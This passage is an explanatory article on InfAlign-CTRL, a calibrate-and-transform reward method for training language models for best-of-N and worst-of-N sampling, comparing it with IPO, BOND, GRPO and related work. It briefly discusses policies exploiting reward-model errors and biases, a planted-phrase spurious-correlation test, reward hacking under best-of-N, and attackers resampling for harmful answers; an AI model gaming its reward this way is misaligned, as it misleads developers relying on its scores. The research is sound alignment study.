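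Their guarantee does not cover worst-of-N, where equal cuts in the share of harmful answers help more as that share gets smaller. Suppose half of a model's answers are harmful. An attacker with four tries gets at least one harmful answer 94% of the time. Cutting the harmful share to 40% lowers this to 87%, while cutting it from 10% to zero lowers it from 34% to zero. Gradual training could therefore settle on a policy that no small change improves, even though a much better one exists.

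### Calibrating the reward

Balashankar and colleagues avoid the repeated updates by choosing the transformed reward before training starts. Their method, InfAlign-CTRL (calibrate-and-transform reinforcement learning), has three steps.

The first step replaces the raw reward with a calibrated reward, the share of the base policy's responses to the same prompt that a response beats, with ties again counting half. The developer estimates it by drawing K responses from the base policy for each training prompt and scoring them once. Suppose that K is 5 and the scores are

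−1.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.9, 6.0

A new response with a score of 0.7 beats three of the five, so its calibrated reward is 3/5 = 0.6. A score of 0.9 beats three and ties with one, giving 3.5/5 = 0.7. A score of 5.0 beats four, giving 0.8. For another prompt whose five scores all lie between 2 and 4, a score of 0.7 has a calibrated reward of 0.

Calibration thus puts all prompts on the same scale. It depends only on the order of the raw scores, so any change that preserves that order leaves the calibrated rewards the same. This loses information about how far apart the raw scores are. In the example, moving from 0.3 to 0.4 counts as much as moving from 0.9 to 6.0, and a disastrous answer may rank only just below a mildly bad one.

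With K samples, the estimate is within

√(log(2/δ) / 2K)

of the true calibrated reward with probability at least 1 − δ. For K = 100, the number used in the experiments, and 95% confidence, this is √(3.69/200), or about 0.14. Halving the error would take four times as many samples. The bound is cautious because it covers all possible responses to a prompt at once. For a single response at the 95th percentile, the typical error is only about 0.02.

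In the second step, the developer chooses a reward transformation Φ that suits the inference-time procedure and applies it to the calibrated reward. The third step is ordinary RLHF with the transformed reward. Balashankar and colleagues used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that repeatedly samples responses and makes limited updates in favour of those with higher rewards. Other RLHF algorithms would also work, since only the reward has changed.

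### Why a toy model is enough

For a large family of procedures, the choice of Φ does not depend on the language model or the reward model, because calibration makes the base policy's scores uniformly distributed. By definition, 30% of the base policy's responses score below its 30th percentile, so a random response has a 30% chance of a calibrated reward below 0.3. The same holds at every percentile, for any prompt, base policy or reward model.

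*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) uses the same fact for a different purpose. The formula for the best RLHF policy contains a normalising constant that is normally impractical to calculate. When rewards are uniformly distributed, the constant is exactly β(exp(1/β) − 1), so the method can train on individual scored responses instead of pairs.

In InfAlign, uniformity means that training with Φ has the same effect on the percentiles for any base policy and reward model. If u is a response's calibrated reward, the best policy produces responses at u with a density proportional to exp(Φ(u)/β).

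The inference-time procedure must also depend only on rank. Balashankar and colleagues call a procedure calibrated if it multiplies each response's probability by a function of the response's percentile under the current policy, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Best-of-N is calibrated. It multiplies the probability by N · u^(N−1), where u is the percentile as a fraction. With N = 4, a response at the 90th percentile becomes 2.9 times as likely as in a single draw, and one at the median becomes half as likely. Worst-of-N multiplies the probability by N · (1 − u)^(N−1). Majority voting, which picks the most common answer, does not fit the definition.

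For procedures of this kind, Theorem 2 states that the inference-time win rate and the KL divergence depend only on Φ, β and the procedure. A developer can therefore compare transformations on a toy model that outputs a random number between 0 and 1, with the number itself as the reward. If F(u) is the chance that the aligned policy's response is at or below percentile u, the best-of-N win rate is

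1 − N ∫ F(u)^N · u^(N−1) du, integrated from 0 to 1

The integral is the chance that the base policy's best response beats the aligned policy's best. For model B, F(u) is 0.5 between the two extremes, so the formula gives 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%, as before.

These results assume that two responses never receive the same reward. This assumption fails for real models, most obviously when a prompt calls for "yes" or "no". The results are then approximate, but reasonably close when each individual response is unlikely.

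### Choosing the transformation

Two earlier methods correspond to particular choices of Φ. The simplest choice is Φ(u) = u, which leaves the calibrated reward unchanged. When users take a single sample, the win rate is the average calibrated reward, so the derivative in Theorem 1 is the calibrated reward itself. This is the objective of identity preference optimisation (IPO), introduced by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues. They wanted a reward with an upper limit because, under the Bradley–Terry model, a response that people always prefer to another must have an infinitely higher reward, and no KL penalty can offset that. IPO uses the probability of winning instead, which cannot exceed 1. It learns directly from pairs of responses, without a separate reward model.

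The second choice is Φ(u) = log u, which gives best-of-N distillation. This technique trains a model so that a single draw resembles the output of best-of-N, which saves the cost of drawing N times. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, derive the target by reweighting the base policy according to how often each response beats a random one. For a continuous model, the target is

N · π_ref(y|x) · u^(N−1) = N · π_ref(y|x) · exp((N − 1) · log u)

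This is the best RLHF policy for the reward log u with β = 1/(N − 1), so imitating best-of-4 corresponds to β = 1/3. In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) derive the same combination of log reward and KL penalty as a lower bound on their training objective. Best-of-N distillation trains a model to be sampled once, whereas InfAlign trains it for a developer who will still draw N responses.

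For that purpose, Balashankar and colleagues propose an exponential transformation:

Φ_t(u) = exp(tu) for t ≥ 0, and −exp(tu) for t < 0

The reward always rises with a response's percentile, but t determines where it rises fastest. The table shows how much the reward rises for an improvement of ten percentiles.

| Improvement | Φ(u) = u | t = 10 | t = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the bottom to the 10th percentile | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.63 |
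| From the 50th to the 60th | 0.1 | 255 | 0.0043 |
| From the 90th to the top | 0.1 | 13,923 | 0.00008 |

Only comparisons within a column matter, because multiplying the reward and β by the same number leaves the best policy unchanged. With t = 10, an improvement at the top raises the reward 55 times as much as an equal improvement in the middle, so training favours occasional excellent answers. With t = −10, nearly all the reward comes from avoiding the worst answers. A large t also magnifies calibration errors. At the 95th percentile, an error of 0.02 changes the reward by about a fifth when t = 10.

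To find good values of t, the team calculated curves of inference-time win rate against KL divergence on the toy model, varying β to move along each curve. They also solved the coupled equations from Theorem 1, which is feasible when a response is a single number. For best-of-N the reward equation becomes

Φ(u) = −N² ∫ F(v)^(N−1) · v^(N−1) dv, integrated from u to 1

When training is very light, the policy stays close to the base policy, so F(v) is approximately v. The integral then gives a constant plus (4/3)u³ for best-of-2 and a constant plus (16/7)u⁷ for best-of-4. As N grows, the ideal reward concentrates more at high values of u, which is why a larger t suits a larger N.

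The solutions to these equations gave the best calculated curves. Exponentials were almost as good, with t = 5 for best-of-2, t = 10 for best-of-4, t = −5 for worst-of-2 and t = −10 for worst-of-4.

The identity transformation was best for single samples, with the logarithm close behind, but both were suboptimal for best-of-N and worst-of-N. The identity did better than the logarithm under best-of-N but worse under worst-of-N. This fits the shape of log u, which rises steeply near zero and is nearly flat at the top. Balashankar and colleagues then tested the exponential transformations on real language models to see whether values of t chosen on the toy model would also work there.

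## InfAlign's test results and limits

The values of t that looked best on the toy model also did best on real language models. Balashankar and colleagues found that InfAlign-CTRL beat rival training methods under both best-of-N and worst-of-N. All the models, including the one used to judge the results, came from Google's PaLM-2 family.

### Models, data and judge

The team used three public datasets in which people had compared two responses to the same prompt. Two come from the AI company Anthropic and contain conversations with an assistant. Raters chose the more helpful reply in one and the more harmful reply in the other, where the less harmful reply counts as preferred. The third dataset contains summaries of Reddit posts.

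The team produced the base policy by fine-tuning PaLM-2 S on the responses that people preferred. The reward model was also a PaLM-2 S, and they calibrated it with 100 base-policy responses per prompt. They then trained policies with β between 0.01 and 0.09 and plotted each policy's win rate against its KL divergence. A method counts as better if it reaches a higher win rate at the same divergence. The baselines were IPO, two forms of best-of-N distillation (BOND and BonBon), and PPO with the raw reward.

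The judge was a larger model, PaLM-2 M, trained on the same preference data. Its choice matched the human preference in 77.7% of helpfulness comparisons, 77.0% of harmlessness comparisons and 76.4% of summary comparisons. The authors point out that human raters often agree with each other less than 77% of the time on these tasks.

### Gains over rival methods

Under best-of-4, InfAlign-CTRL's win rate was up to 3% higher than the best competing method's on helpfulness and up to 8% higher on summaries. Under worst-of-4, it was up to 5% higher on harmlessness. The best settings were t = 10 for best-of-4 and t = −10 for worst-of-4, as the toy model predicted. The paper does not specify whether these maximum gaps are relative or in percentage points. It also credits the harmlessness gain to calibration "based on the median rewards per-prompt", a variant it does not describe.

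The main gains come from calibration and transformation together, but the single-sample results suggest that calibration also matters by itself. With the identity transformation, InfAlign-CTRL did better than competing methods on helpfulness and harmlessness and about as well on summaries. IPO has the same ideal policy in theory, so this advantage must come from how training approaches that policy rather than from a better goal.

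The team also varied N on the helpfulness data. For best-of-2, t = 5 did better than t = 10, again as predicted, but both settings beat the competing methods at N = 2, 4 and 32. A developer who guesses N wrongly may therefore still benefit. The gains on helpfulness and summaries were larger at N = 32 than at N = 4.

The authors estimate that calibration took about 29% of the training time. They count 100 forward passes per prompt for calibration and 80 passes through the data for training, each requiring three times as much computation as a forward pass because it also updates the model. That gives 100/(100 + 240).

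### The comparison with GRPO

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a training algorithm that Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. For each prompt, it samples a group of responses from the current policy and compares their rewards. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) gives the score for response i as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes responses with positive scores more likely and responses with negative scores less likely. Like calibration, GRPO's scoring puts prompts on a common scale, but it preserves the relative distances between rewards. It turns the five rewards from the earlier calibration example (−1.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.9 and 6.0) into −1.0, −0.4, −0.4, −0.2 and 1.9. The outlier, 6.0, pushes the second-best response below average, whereas that response's calibrated reward is 0.7.

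InfAlign-CTRL matched GRPO on single samples and beat it under best-of-4. The best-of-4 result is unsurprising because GRPO was optimizing for single samples. GRPO might also have done better with a full run, since the team restricted it to one iteration of its outer loop, which kept the base policy fixed, and to two passes through the prompts.

The authors present their method as a way to avoid the compute needed to sample many responses during training. In this comparison, however, they deliberately made the total number of samples similar. GRPO drew 100 responses per prompt in each of two epochs, for a total of 200. InfAlign-CTRL drew 100 per prompt for calibration and, if it sampled one response per prompt in each of its 80 epochs, another 80 during training.

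### Planted phrases

Another experiment tested whether calibration makes reward models less reliant on spurious correlations. The team added "Sure" to the start of preferred responses in the helpfulness data, and a stock refusal to those in the harmlessness data. In the test data, they added the phrases to the rejected responses instead, so a reward model that had learned to favour the phrase would choose wrongly. The calibrated models were more accurate than the uncalibrated ones.

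This result is hard to explain from the method. Calibration never reverses the order of two responses to the same prompt, so it cannot turn a wrong choice into a right one. At most it can create a tie, when none of the sampled base-policy responses scores between the two. The authors mention training "calibrated reward models", so the improvement may come from a separately trained model, but they do not explain the training. The experiment also measures only the reward model's accuracy, not whether a policy trained on the calibrated reward exploits fewer of that reward's errors.

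### How far to trust the judge

A judge that makes random errors makes real gains look smaller. If it is right 77% of the time, a true win rate of 60% appears as 0.6 × 0.77 + 0.4 × 0.23, or about 55%. Errors that the judge shares with the reward model are more worrying because they can create measured gains that people would not notice. That is a real risk here because both are PaLM-2 models trained on the same preferences, and no human raters compared the final outputs.

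*Reuse Your Rewards* (Wu, Balashankar and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, did use human raters. It tested whether a reward model trained in one language could align a model in another. At best, raters preferred the aligned model's responses to the unaligned model's in 70% of cases or slightly more. Sometimes the foreign-language reward model worked better than one trained in the same language as the aligned model. Wu and colleagues suggest that a policy has less chance to exploit a reward model's bias toward particular words if it rarely writes in the language the reward model was trained in.

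Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, offer a way to allow for a judge's errors when testing whether a model's failure rate is below a limit α. Balashankar contributed to the paper as an adviser. People label a small set of responses, which gives estimates of the judge's true positive rate (TPR), the share of real failures it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR), the share of good responses it flags. A model that fails exactly at the limit should then have a judged failure rate of

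α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) · α

The model passes only if its judged failure rate is below α′ by a margin that covers the uncertainty in the estimates.

Suppose the limit is 25%, and people find 15 failures among 100 responses. The judge catches 9 of the 15 failures and wrongly flags 4 of the 85 good responses, so α′ is 18.5%. A developer who ignored the judge's errors and used 25% as the pass mark could approve a model that really fails 36% of the time.

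The safety margin makes the test stricter, though. Even if the judge labels another 10,000 responses, the pass mark at the usual 5% error level falls to 12.6%, which corresponds to a true failure rate of about 14%. A model that fails 15% of the time would probably not pass, although the 100 human labels alone would be enough to approve it. In this example, the judge is too weak to help. Feng and colleagues derive exactly when a judge improves on human labels alone.

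Their experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot responses broadly agreed with the theory. An existing technique, prediction-powered inference, usually detected safe models more often than their test did. The authors defend their test because it shows what kind of errors the judge makes. The test handles only pass-or-fail judgements, so it cannot directly correct InfAlign's win rates, which come from comparing pairs of responses.

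### Which uses the method covers

InfAlign's practical theory covers only procedures that depend on a response's rank. This excludes majority voting, tree search (which explores several partial answers and extends the promising ones), and chain-of-thought reasoning (in which a model writes out intermediate steps). Takakura and colleagues note that InfAlign-CTRL also works with only a single reward and measures success only by win rate. Their method removes all three limits. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) derives separate training objectives for majority voting and best-of-N.

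One experiment tested "rewind-and-repeat", a procedure slightly outside the theory. The model keeps generating responses until one beats 85% of the base policy's responses or it has made 32 attempts. The base policy needs 6.6 attempts on average. The theory requires a procedure that depends only on a response's rank under the current policy, but here the base policy sets the threshold. Exponential transformations still did better than the rival methods on the helpfulness data.

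Worst-of-N represents only an attacker who repeats the same request, while real misuse is more varied.

InfAlign applies the KL penalty to the model itself, not to the answers left after selection, so that the model stays useful for other tasks. Balashankar and colleagues support this choice with a theorem about log-linear models, a simple class in which fixed features of a response determine its probability. They say that for these models, the penalty has the same effect as continuing to train on the original fine-tuning examples while also raising the reward.

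The proof mistakenly expands KL(π_ref ‖ π) instead of InfAlign's penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref). The two generally differ but are nearly equal when the policies are close. The argument is therefore a reasonable guide when training changes the policy only slightly, but it is not an exact result.

### Other ways to train for best-of-N

*Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024) concentrates on problems with right or wrong answers. If a model fails with probability p, at least one of N attempts succeeds with probability 1 − pᴺ. A small rise in the success rate of each attempt raises this probability by N · pᴺ⁻¹ times as much. For N = 32, this multiplier is 23 when the model fails 99% of the time, 1.2 at 90%, and almost zero at 50%, so training focuses on hard problems.

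InfAlign's exponential transformation would also favour hard problems, although the authors did not test it on right-or-wrong rewards. If the base policy solves a problem 10% of the time, a right answer has a calibrated reward of 0.95 and a wrong one 0.45. If it solves the problem 90% of the time, the values are 0.55 and 0.05. With t = 10, the gap between the transformed rewards for right and wrong answers is 55 times as large for the hard problem. Right-or-wrong rewards produce many ties, so InfAlign's theorems about the best transformation would not apply.

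Chow and colleagues tested Gemma 2B, a small Google model. On competition mathematics problems, the share with at least one correct answer in 32 tries (pass@32) rose from 60% to 67%. On programming problems, pass@16 rose from 61.6% to 67.1%, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it to 59.8%.

Selecting a correct answer is a separate problem from generating one. Before training, the model produced a correct answer within 32 tries on 60% of the mathematics problems, but a learned checker selected a correct answer on only 26.8%. Training with that checker raised the share to 30.8%. InfAlign has the same weakness because it trains on the reward model's ranking, and a better policy cannot fix a bad choice among its answers. Sriraman and Block show that best-of-N remains open to reward hacking even when win rate is the goal, and they propose a variant that provably prevents it.

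Balashankar and colleagues criticise Chow's objective for having no KL penalty, and so nothing to preserve the model's other abilities. This is true of the objective as written, but in practice Chow and colleagues added a KL penalty that keeps the model close to an "anchor" policy, a moving average of its own earlier versions. This limits sudden changes, but because the anchor moves during training, it ties the model less closely to the original than InfAlign's penalty does.

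Other researchers train directly for pass@k or for max@k, which extends pass@k to rewards of any value by averaging the highest reward among k responses. Unlike InfAlign, which uses a response's chance of beating the base policy, these methods use the size of the reward and recalculate each response's value from the current policy's samples. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) starts with a large k to encourage varied attempts and lowers it during training, which often gives strong results on single attempts too. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) proposes a calculation that makes this training more stable.

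Sampling many responses for every training prompt takes a lot of compute. Li, Qian and Mou (2026) therefore estimate the value of best-of-N from far fewer than N responses in *What should post-training optimize?* They assume that the upper part of the reward distribution follows a normal curve and extrapolate from the best quarter of the sampled responses. Their objective is the average best-of-N reward, with the KL penalty on the model, as in InfAlign. They trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, with 64 responses per prompt. The table gives average reward-model scores.

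| Training method | Single response | Best-of-128 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, not normalised | −1.13 | 12.15 |
| GRPO, normalised | 0.45 | 13.12 |
| Chow and colleagues | −1.72 | 12.01 |
| Li and colleagues | 0.58 | 13.72 |

Normalisation alone accounts for more than half of the improvement over the weakest GRPO baseline. This fits InfAlign's finding that putting prompts on a common scale helps even without a special transformation. A separate language model, DeepSeek-v4 Pro, rated the new method's best-of-128 responses above normalised GRPO's in 136 of 250 cases (54%), which is too close to half to rule out chance. The new method also beat unnormalised GRPO on a larger Llama model and on Qwen3-4B. Li and colleagues cite InfAlign but did not test it, so their results support the general idea on newer models but do not replicate InfAlign-CTRL.

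These studies had different results on whether training for best-of-N makes single responses worse. Li and colleagues' method improved both single responses and best-of-N results. Chow and colleagues trained a model for best-of-32, and its accuracy on single attempts also rose, from 22% to 26%. Takakura and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to be both helpful and harmless, and their method beat standard training only when they used best-of-N afterwards. Those two goals often conflict, so the model benefits from producing varied responses for a user to choose from, but any single response may suit one goal at the expense of the other.
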